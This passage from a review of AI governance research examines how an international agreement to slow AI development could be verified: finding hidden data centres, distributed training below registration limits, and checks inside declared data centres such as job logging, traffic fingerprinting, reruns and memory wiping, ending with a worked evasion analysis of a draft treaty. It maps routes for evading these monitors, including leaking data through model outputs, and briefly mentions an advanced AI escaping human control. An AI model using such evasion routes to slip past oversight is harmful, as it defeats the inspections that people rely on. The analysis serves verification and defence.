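Scher acknowledges that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. Educating researchers about the rules may discourage violations, but it gives other governments little evidence of whether any have occurred. Signed statements from employees require few resources but would be ineffective against a competent state. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best against covert projects, and automated code review to work best in declared organisations.

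Some of these measures have good precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But those programmes operate inside one country, under a government that wants to know about violations. An employee of a secret state project would be informing on their own government, so Scher suggests asylum for the whistleblower's family as well.

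Researchers are easier to monitor than small clusters because there are few of them. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of researchers who matter, and guesses that a legal ban would cut their total effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level. The guess is more convincing for companies and universities, which generally obey the law, than for a project run by the state that is supposed to enforce the ban.

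Automation undermines this advantage. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A project that once needed 200 researchers might then need a few trusted officials, a capable model and some hidden chips. It would have far fewer potential whistleblowers and almost nobody for inspectors to interview. Inspectors could monitor AI systems more closely than it would be ethical to monitor people, but only on chips they know about.

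The catalogue also leaves open which research an agreement should forbid. A ban on all new training would be fairly easy to check, because inspectors would only have to distinguish training from the use of existing models. A ban on research that "advances AI capabilities" would require inspectors to judge what each experiment might lead to, and a state could disguise forbidden work as safety research or ordinary engineering.

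## What hidden computing power costs and how it is found

A covert project can put its undeclared chips in one building, where they work efficiently but use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. It can instead spread them across many small sites that look ordinary, but then training is less efficient and more people have to keep the secret.

### One hidden site

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat most clearly distinguishes a data centre from other buildings in satellite photographs. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how this equipment becomes harder to recognise as sites get smaller, assuming that every 1,000 H100-equivalents use about 1 megawatt (MW).

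| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | If nobody hides the site | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Satellites find it | Difficult to hide, but nobody can rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Satellites mostly find it | It may well escape |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Hard to tell from other buildings | Informants and records are the main hope |
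| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | No distinctive sign from outside | Informants and records are the main hope |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building, which may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. But in a country with a million of these smaller buildings, 30,000 would still have one at that rate. Analysts could exclude those with only a small rooftop unit, but would need other evidence to check the rest.

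Electricity records have the same weakness. A data centre uses power steadily day and night, while most businesses use less at night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. A hidden site drawing 0.1 MW would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Inspectors would also need the records from the local electricity company, which a cheating government could order to falsify them.

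The largest sites are easy to spot when nobody is hiding them. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a campus in Inner Mongolia with up to 286 MW of power for AI computing. The images show that data centres replaced whole villages. A government building a secret site would try to avoid such traces. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they did not study deliberate concealment in depth.

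### The test behind the 10-megawatt figure

The claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW is based on one small study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer wrote a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the test sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

The limit may be below 10 MW. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might have recognised a 5 MW site. Four misses are also weak evidence that it never recognises small sites. Even if it recognised 53 per cent of them, it would miss four in a row 5 per cent of the time.

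The test is even less informative about hidden sites, because Clymer could score the program only on data centres that were already known. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Negotiators should therefore treat 10 MW as a rough guide for undisguised sites. As chips become more efficient, 10 MW will also power more of them.

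### Many small sites

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would require governments to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cheater could try to keep each site below that size and connect the sites over the internet. Each site, or small group of sites, would train its own copy of the model on different examples, and the copies would occasionally exchange compressed updates and average them.

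Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator to estimate what hidden computing power would cost. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind the draft treaty, so the paper tests the institute's own proposal. The simulated cheater is a well-funded developer that the authorities are actively searching for. It has at most 16 H100-equivalents at each site and home-grade internet connections, which are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre.

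The cheater has up to 740 days to train the model. A longer run would be pointless, because a rival that started later with better technology and more money would overtake it. The longest sensible run, in years, is

T = 1 / (g<sub>H</sub> + g<sub>S</sub> + g<sub>I</sub>)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates (as natural logarithms) of chip performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow the three to 6, 50 and 3 per cent a year, which gives about two years. So a treaty that slows AI progress also gives the cheater more time for each run.

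The simulator then finds the cheapest hardware that exceeds each of three compute thresholds. The first threshold comes from a proposed ban on training, and exceeding either of the other two triggers legal duties for developers.

| Threshold | Source | Sites | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Draft treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
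| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

The last column shows how much compute one efficient data centre would need to train an equally good model. It is lower than the threshold in the two larger cases because small sites cannot hold a large model in memory, so the cheater has to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient. From the second row to the third, the cost rises by a factor of more than 120, but the quality-adjusted compute rises by a factor of only about three. A cheater using small sites can therefore exceed the Californian threshold without getting a model as good as one efficient data centre would produce with the same compute.

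The lowest of the three cost estimates is the most certain. The largest published training run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The first threshold is about twice that, and the third is about 200 times that. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, but the third case needs more than 2,000. Rahman also assumes that the cheater has enough good training data, which is doubtful at the top of the range.

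A cheater that wanted to reach the same compute in six months would need at least four times as many chips, which would raise the cost of the cheapest violation to more than $6 million. Any government could afford that. Chip supply need not be an obstacle either. The three cases use 32, 544 and about 75,000 chips, while the low end of Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 is 290,000 H100-equivalents.

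### A memory limit and its effect

The draft treaty already banned distributed training, because its definition of a cluster included chips connected to work together. But if inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it belonged to a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how Rahman's work led the institute to change the definition. A site must now be registered if it has either more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s.

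The old rule counted only computing speed, so a cheater could choose chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. For example, fifty older A100 chips stay just under the speed limit but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for a much larger model. Under the new rule, the cheater has to run a smaller model at each site or split a model between sites, which wastes computing power.

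MIRI reported in April 2026 that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. In May, Rahman estimated a cost increase of roughly 50 per cent for a model of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, with the same fivefold increase in sites. A state could still afford either increase, but it would need 170 sites instead of 34, which would give informants and inspectors many more chances to expose the project.

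The new rule mainly affects set-ups in the middle of the range. Rahman's cheapest set-ups for 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP already use 16 H100s at each site, so they comply with the memory limit. The two-site violation of the draft treaty would still cost $1.6 million.

Rahman therefore considers it alongside other countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Effect on non-state groups | Effect on a state | Burden on others |
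|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Capping each site's internet connection at 10 megabits a second would raise the cost of reaching 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion, but the cap could not be enforced. The average American connection downloads at 310 megabits a second, and a government could not slow every household to catch a few cheaters.

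Chip tracking is more promising because distributed training wastes computing power and so needs more chips. A trusted server could also check a chip's location by timing its reply, since no signal travels faster than light. Most chips already in use lack the software for these checks, so the checks would not find a hidden stock of older chips.

None of the six measures gets a high rating against a state, the kind of cheater that matters most in an international agreement. MIRI argues that a hidden network would need tens of thousands of sites and that its technicians could not all keep the secret. That is a good argument against a very large project, but by Rahman's figures a smaller one might need only a few dozen or a few hundred sites, which a state could staff with people it trusts.

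### How much could China divert?

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, instead estimates how many chips a state could hide in total. It recommends Plan A, under which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, publish all AI research and develop AI slowly until 2040.

The supplement "Covert AI Projects" considers a scenario in which China begins diverting chips one year before the deal. It estimates that China could have 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power hidden when the deal starts, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The modellers see an 80 per cent chance that the true share lies within this range.

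The estimate assumes that both countries act competently, China in carrying out the diversion and the United States in carrying out Plan A's policies. If American officials were slow or careless, China could hide more. Even "without unambiguous evidence," the United States might have strong suspicions, as it did about the SS-16 missiles at Plesetsk, and would then have to decide whether to act on them.

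In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval corresponds to 200,000 to 2.8 million of them. One reader cited the supplement's median as 1.5 million, and a member of the team replied that this figure did not account for detection. The covert Chinese project in the scenario uses about 500,000.

Estimates of chip smuggling suggest that these numbers are plausible. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's total. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese users reach remotely probably make up almost half. But smugglers had to evade export controls only while moving the chips, whereas a covert project would have to hide them for years while they were running.

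A large project is harder to hide than a small one. At 1 MW for every 1,000 H100-equivalents, a project with 500,000 would need 500 MW, or 50 sites of 10 MW each. Even if chips were four times as efficient by 2029, it would need about a dozen such sites. If each of 50 sites had an independent 2 per cent chance of exposure in a year, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would be found within the year. This supports the team's view that other countries would very likely detect a project of this size eventually, though its members are less sure of that than of other parts of the plan.

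Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's authors, wrote in *Plan A* the day after the scenario came out that many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. Larsen also lists questions the team has not settled, such as whether anyone can tell early on that a model is secure against theft. The estimate and its interval are therefore best read as the informed judgement of a group whose members disagreed.

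### What a hidden share could achieve

A hidden 0.1 per cent would be a large violation of an agreement with a fixed limit on training. At 40 per cent of full speed, 200,000 H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than four hours. They would reach the loosest proposed limit, 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, in about five months.

Plan A treats hidden computing power as less of a concern because the declared projects in its scenario keep growing. Larsen gives the team's best guess that a project with a tenth of the compute would develop advanced AI about six times more slowly, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. If this rule also holds for smaller projects, one with a twentieth of a leading company's compute would need about ten years (between 5 and 15) to do what the company does in one.

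Some readers doubted this. One asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to finish work that the leading companies were a year from finishing when the pause began. Another pointed out that by some estimates a human brain does about as much computing as one H100, so 1.5 million H100s ought to be enough for a very powerful AI. The comparison suggests that the hardware might be sufficient, but the project would still have to discover how to use it, and the experiments needed for that also take compute.

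Better algorithms would make the hidden chips more useful every year. Rahman takes the recent improvement in training efficiency to be threefold a year and assumes it would slow to 50 per cent a year under a strict treaty. After five years at the slower rate, 500,000 hidden H100s could do what previously took about 3.8 million. At the faster rate, they could do what previously took more than 120 million. These figures are probably too high for a small project, because some new methods work only on very large clusters.

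Plan A makes this problem worse in one way, because a covert project could read all the published research. The team responds that algorithms spread easily but chips do not, so Plan A tries to slow work on algorithms and get most progress from adding chips. Under a complete halt, by contrast, declared projects would stand still, and a hidden project that improved its algorithms for ten years might overtake them with only 100,000 chips.

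This answer is convincing if the danger is that China gains a lead, but weaker if any sufficiently advanced AI could escape human control, because a slow project could still build such an AI after everyone else had stopped at a safer level. The team expects lie detectors and better inspections to rule out covert projects by 2040, but that depends on those tools working.

### Growing compute and the time to respond

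Other governments also need time to react when they discover cheating. Gan, an economist, models two countries that have paused work on more capable AI but keep building data centres. The follower is six months behind the leader. If it secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower gets most of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, and has less left to learn from them as the gap closes.

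In the model, the stock of chips doubles every six months. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, the speed of research doubles only once a year. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore needs less time to catch up, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

To see when this breaks the agreement, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating without a response, and 1.0 for an open race. If the leader detects the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries race. With a probability p of timely detection, cheating does not pay when

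1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5

so p must be at least 32 per cent. If monitoring finds evidence at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>. To reach 32 per cent, m × w has to be at least 0.383.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. So m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. The countries therefore need a response window of at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.9 months.

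| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth, and both countries would be better off racing, but the pause in Plan A is supposed to last five years.

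The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the inputs. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, or if the stock of chips doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If monitoring cost twice as much, cooperation could never begin. Verified safety research on both sides makes cooperation less dangerous and therefore more valuable, so it lasts longer. An agreement also requires the countries to differ enough. A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

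Gan judges monitoring by whether it deters cheating, and a cheater who ignored the risk of being caught would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. If the leader wanted a 90 per cent chance of timely detection at the start of the pause, monitoring would cost about 5.2, more than three times what each country gains from the agreement. In older arms control terms, the monitoring in this example could be "adequate" but not "effective".

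The payoffs are invented, so the trend is more informative than the date. Gan also assumes that a follower who cheats gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the leader's paused AI. In the same model, a leader that waited out a full three-year pause would still be the first to build AI better than top human experts in every field. If only that final milestone matters, the follower's cheating would not be decisive.

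In the model, the secret programme also has the follower's full research capacity. A project with a fraction of a per cent of the world's chips would be far slower, and if inspectors tracked new chips, its stock would not double every six months. Gan's shrinking window therefore better describes a country that secretly misuses its declared data centres, or openly leaves the agreement, than one with a few hidden sites.

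Adding chips during a pause leaves a hidden project further behind, as Plan A intends, but it also gives every government more computing power to use if the agreement fails. Larsen reports that Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls these extra chips "dry tinder", and suggests exploring a version of Plan A that limits chips instead of algorithms. A cap on chips would remove the cause Gan gives for a shrinking response window. But hidden chips would then be a larger share of the world's total, so inspectors would have to find smaller stocks.

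## Cheating inside declared data centres

Most of a country's AI chips are likely to be in declared data centres. Inspectors can visit and count the chips, but they cannot see what the chips compute, and chips used to run models for customers can also train a forbidden model. A country that declared 10 million H100-equivalents and misused 5 per cent of them would have 500,000 for secret work, without having to smuggle chips or hide a building. The covert Chinese project in *AI 2040* uses the same number.

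Researchers have proposed four main checks.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | False report it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | A record of every job | Shares of computing time by purpose | Totals that do not add up, mislabelled jobs |
| Recording traffic | All data entering and leaving the data centre | Short fingerprints of the data | Records that the host changes or invents later |
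| Rerunning work | Inputs, model and settings of randomly chosen jobs | A match or mismatch with the recorded output | Training reported as customer service |
| Clearing memory | Random-looking data that fills the machine | Timed answers about what it has stored | Claims that a machine kept nothing from its last job |

### Logging every job

Dean and Larsen proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026) that AI companies log all their computing work and publish regular summaries. Each log entry would give the chip-hours, user and chip type, and often the model, code or data. The company would classify jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and an outside auditor would check the classification. In one example, 64 per cent of the computing power goes to research on more capable AI, 19 per cent serves customers and 7 per cent is idle.

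Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI development short of switching off the chips needs verified disclosures of how compute is allocated. Without them, a company could continue the restricted work wherever nobody was monitoring.

Dean and Larsen list seven ways to game their own system. Five affect the logging itself. In the other two, a company uses computing power outside its log or classifies capability research as something else. Misclassification is hard to rule out because the definition of capability research has many borderline cases. To address both, the company would explicitly deny doing either, ideally in a document that carries legal liability. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it says are not capability research, chosen at random in proportion to their computing time.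 If a fifth of that computing time were mislabelled, the 30 would almost certainly include some of it. If only 2 per cent were mislabelled, the chance would be 45 per cent, and the auditor would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the company's description.

Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that added audits could hold the error to about 6 per cent even during a slowdown. That is still large, because their plan would cap capability research at 15 per cent of a company's computing power. If the error is 6 per cent of the total, a company that reported 15 per cent might be using 21. In the version on their organisation's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are not very confident in any given detail.

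### Splitting work to stay under a limit

A cheater can also log every job and still break a limit on training. The training run in the earlier example used 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If it were split into 36 equal jobs, each continuing from the last, every job would be below the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider this method, along with running parts of the work at the same time under different accounts and disguising training as something else. They propose relying on cloud companies, which already record most of the necessary information, such as what hardware a customer rents, for how long, and how much data moves in and out. The companies would also verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, which could then connect jobs from different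 providers.

The two researchers aim to delay secret training rather than make it impossible. They assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, and count the method as a success if it forces the cheater to take three years or more. Rahman gives the cheater 740 days, because a treaty would slow its rivals too. For a treaty of that kind, 18 months is therefore probably too short a limit, but forcing the cheater to take three years would still be enough.

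This conclusion comes from analysing possible cases, not from a trial, and it assumes that cloud companies are honest. That assumption is reasonable when a customer is trying to evade its own government's rules, but it fails when the government itself is cheating, because the government can tell the cloud company what to report.

### Measuring the power supply

Inspectors can check a log without relying on the host's software by measuring the electricity a chip uses. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current with an external coil. A program learned the patterns of permitted work (idling and running finished models) and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, after a median of three seconds.

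It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips with one sensor each would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could use the alarms to choose which jobs to examine, but not as evidence of a violation.

More seriously, if the host secretly trains a model while the program is learning what permitted work looks like, the program may later miss hidden training, with no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the first recording closely.

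### Fingerprinting the traffic

Logs are easy to rewrite, so inspectors also need a record that the host cannot change. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes recording a hash of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work out secret data from its hash. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the host keeps the data. If inspectors later select any of the hashes, the host must produce data that match them.

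Two rival states would not trust each other's electronics, since a factory can sabotage a chip in ways that are almost impossible to find. The design therefore relies on glass splitters, which copy the light in an optical fibre and are simple enough for both sides to inspect. It works in four steps:

1. A device overwrites the spare fields in each packet of data, where the host could hide a message. Both sides supply the random numbers for this, and each commits to its numbers before seeing the other's.
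2. The device releases the packets on a fixed schedule, which greatly limits how much information their timing can carry.
3. A processor that the inspectors rely on calculates the hashes. A splitter gives the host a copy of what the processor sends out, so the host can check that only hashes are leaving.
4. The host's own equipment adjusts the timing of the hashes, in case the inspectors' processor is using it to leak secrets. Another splitter lets the inspectors check that the host has not altered them.

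This is meant to stop the results of a secret job from getting out, but it does not stop the job from running. It works only if guards and sensors block other routes out, such as radio signals.

The largest remaining route for leaking data is the AI's answers. The same model can give slightly different answers for innocent technical reasons, and a host could hide data in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. The remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable, so that any difference needs an explanation. A host could also send short messages by faking breakdowns, but only at about a kilobit a day, and inspectors can look for unusual failure rates.

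Nobody has yet tested the complete device in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Existing network equipment works at such speeds, and the designers think a small engineering team could build a demonstration in a few months.

### Rerunning a random sample

A matching hash proves that the host has not changed the data, but not that the declared job produced them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes how inspectors can check this by repeating some of the work. The inspectors choose hashes at random, and the host feeds the matching data, the model and its settings into a sealed group of computers inside the data centre. These computers repeat the job and compare the result with the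 record. If the host declared that the chips were answering a customer's question when they were training a model, the rerun should not reproduce the recorded output.

The chance of choosing at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, as in the earlier formula, where p is now the share of false records and n is the number of reruns. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 reruns give a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one false record.

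| Reruns | 1% of records false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so a data centre that handles a billion requests a day needs no more reruns than one that handles a million. This makes the check practical and large-scale cheating very risky. In the earlier deterrence example, deterring the cheater with a huge potential gain required a 93 per cent chance of detection. About 2,660 reruns would provide that if 0.1 per cent of the records were false.

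The calculation assumes that every rerun of a false record exposes it. If only half did, 3,000 reruns would catch the same cheater 78 per cent of the time. The host must also commit to its records before it learns which ones the inspectors will choose. Inspectors cannot sample a job that leaves no record, so they also need the traffic recording and checks that the declared jobs account for all the chips' time.

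A rerun can also fail to match the original result when nobody has cheated, because chips round their calculations and the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits. Cankaya argues that a rerun can match exactly if the host records details such as the software version and how many requests the chips handled together. Even then, if one honest rerun in 10,000 failed to match because of a fault, 3,000 reruns would have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The two sides would need to agree on how to investigate a mismatch before anyone called it cheating.

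### Clearing the memory

A host could try to train a forbidden model a little at a time between declared jobs, storing its progress on the machines. Clearing the memory would destroy that progress. The host's promise to clear it is not enough, so the engineering firm Amodo Design is developing a way to prove that the memory has been cleared.

The inspectors send the machine a short starting number. The machine uses it to calculate a long series of values, each depending on earlier ones, until they fill its memory. The inspectors then ask for the values at random places and allow about a millisecond for each answer. In Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, the main processor could do about 40,900 steps of the calculation in that time, but recalculating a missing value would take at least 65,536 steps. A machine that answers in time must therefore have stored the values, which leaves almost no room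 for anything else.

Amodo Design tried the method on a tray of Nvidia H200 chips and on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. On the Raspberry Pi, the method cleared more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory. Amodo Design estimates from the H200 results that clearing the working memory of one tray of newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes. Doing this once a day would take up 3 per cent of the tray's computing time.

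Disks are much slower to fill. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second slowed to a small fraction of that speed and took about 95 minutes to fill. At this rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would need about 24 hours. Filling several drives at once or keeping the disks away from the chips might help, and Amodo Design plans to study both.

Some gaps would remain even with faster disks. The operating system and drivers need some memory to run the test, and the firm hopes to keep this amount below about a gigabyte. Network switches also have their own memory. All connected machines must undergo the test together, because the host could otherwise move its secret data between them. Nobody has shown that this works for a whole rack or a data centre.

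### Does more checking expose more secrets?

Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. Coe and Vaynman explained why states refuse inspections that would reveal their weaknesses. Daley adds that in AI, limiting what inspectors see leaves doubts about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI tools for analysing the evidence do not solve this, because they help inspectors infer secrets as well as detect cheating.

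Engineers have responded by designing checks that give inspectors the result but not the underlying data. Under the MIRI design, the data never leave the building. Each side brings its own computer to the sealed area, a third party may supply another, and no result is released unless the computers agree. If the job passes, the inspectors learn little more than that it passed. This is a stronger version of the information barrier that Britain and Norway developed for warheads, because neither side has to trust a device the other could have altered.

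A zero-knowledge proof would go further. It is a mathematical method that lets the host prove it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the private data, so no inspector's computer would need to handle them. Cankaya cites a test in which one older A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single step of a modest language model. At that speed, 28 chips could produce 3,000 proofs in about a day. Proofs for the largest models would take longer, but sampling reduces the amount of computation needed. Cankaya has since called the working paper outdated because it underestimated how soon such proofs could be practical.

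These methods weaken Daley's argument where the rule is precise, such as a ban on running any model that is not on an approved list. They help less where someone has to judge what the work was for. Checking that nobody used a model for a banned purpose means reading its output, probably with another AI system, and a host would worry about what confidential information that system might extract. Cankaya also wants inspectors to be able to re-examine old records with better software. This would deter cheaters because they cannot know what future software will find, but the same uncertainty could worry the host.

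### How ready the tools are

None of the four checks was ready for use between rival governments in early December 2026. Logging is the closest, since companies already collect much of the data, but it is also the easiest for a government to falsify. The power sensor has worked in an experiment, memory clearing has worked on small systems, and traffic fingerprinting is still a design. Interest in these methods is growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss them and related methods.

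*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that measures of this kind might take about a year to put in place. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger and self-described non-expert, concludes that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites until the tools were ready. A shutdown would be much easier to verify, because an idle data centre uses little power and gives off little heat, but it would also cut off the data centres' customers.

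## An evasion analysis worked through for one AI agreement

Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. It sets exact limits, so an analyst can test it against a particular cheater. The example below uses published figures where they exist and invented ones elsewhere, including every probability of detection. Its percentages are therefore only illustrations, but it shows how the steps fit together and which guesses most need better evidence.

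### The rules and the cheater

The draft bans training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It also bans using more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train an existing model further. Any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Governments must register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, are connected by very fast links or work together on a job. Each government has 120 days to list its clusters and move them into monitored buildings.

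The United States and China form an Executive Council, and a challenge inspection needs the consent of both. The host must then open the site within 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

The cheater in this example is one of those two states. In the year before signing, it buys chips, prepares buildings and chooses staff, all of which is still legal. It wants a forbidden model within about two years of the agreement entering into force. It would veto any inspection of its hidden sites, so the example assumes that challenge inspections add nothing to the chance of detection. A veto would look suspicious, but it would not prove a violation.

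### Step 1: decide what counts as a significant violation

A run just over 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would break the agreement but might change little, because 50 to 100 models had already passed that limit by mid-2025. The cheater could also have trained a bigger model legally before signing. A secret run would matter only if it produced a better model than states already had.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. The example assumes that 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is enough for a significant violation when combined with methods discovered since signing. That is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023, so the assumption makes this a demanding test of the agreement. Step 6 varies it.

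### Step 2: label the inputs

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second | Measured |
| Share of that speed reached in training | 50% | Assumed |
| Cost of one H100 with its server and network | $50,000 | Modelled |
| Small sites needed for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 34 | Modelled |
| Yearly chance that any one person in the project exposes it | 0.2% | Assumed |
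| Yearly chance that outsiders find a hidden site of 1,000 chips | 5% | Assumed |
| The same for 333 chips | 2% | Assumed |
| The same for 50 chips or fewer | 0.5% | Assumed |
| Chance that instruments catch training at a declared site | 90% | Assumed |
| Chance that they catch a run split between declared and hidden sites | 80% | Assumed |

The cost and the number of small sites come from Rahman. The 5 per cent figure for a larger site is low because its cooling equipment looks ordinary, and Baker and colleagues expect well-hidden sites with strong security to be hard to monitor.

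*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) provides some evidence for the 90 per cent. It describes a method that looks for training in five-minute stretches of a site's power use. Most disguises failed against it, and those that worked made the training slower or less effective. If the method wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent stretches, a site watched for 117 days would produce about 337 false alarms, give or take a few dozen. A cheater whose disguise kept the share of flagged stretches down to 2 per cent would still produce about 674 alarms. This assumes that alarms are independent and that the meter can be trusted, so the example allows a 10 per cent chance that the host defeats the instruments.

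### Step 3: score the routes

Every person and every hidden site adds some risk of exposure, meaning evidence strong enough for other governments to act on. If the risks are independent, then

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − a)<sup>N</sup> × (1 − b)<sup>M</sup>

where a is the yearly risk from each person, b is the yearly risk from each site, N is the number of people multiplied by the years they work, and M is the same for sites. The year of preparation counts, because a satellite photograph from that year could still lead analysts to the site.

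With 1,000 H100s, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes 117 days, which brings the whole project to 1.32 years. For 60 people at one site, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.998<sup>79</sup> × 0.95<sup>1.32</sup>, or about 20 per cent. For routes that use declared sites, the chance of staying hidden is also multiplied by the chance that the instruments fail.

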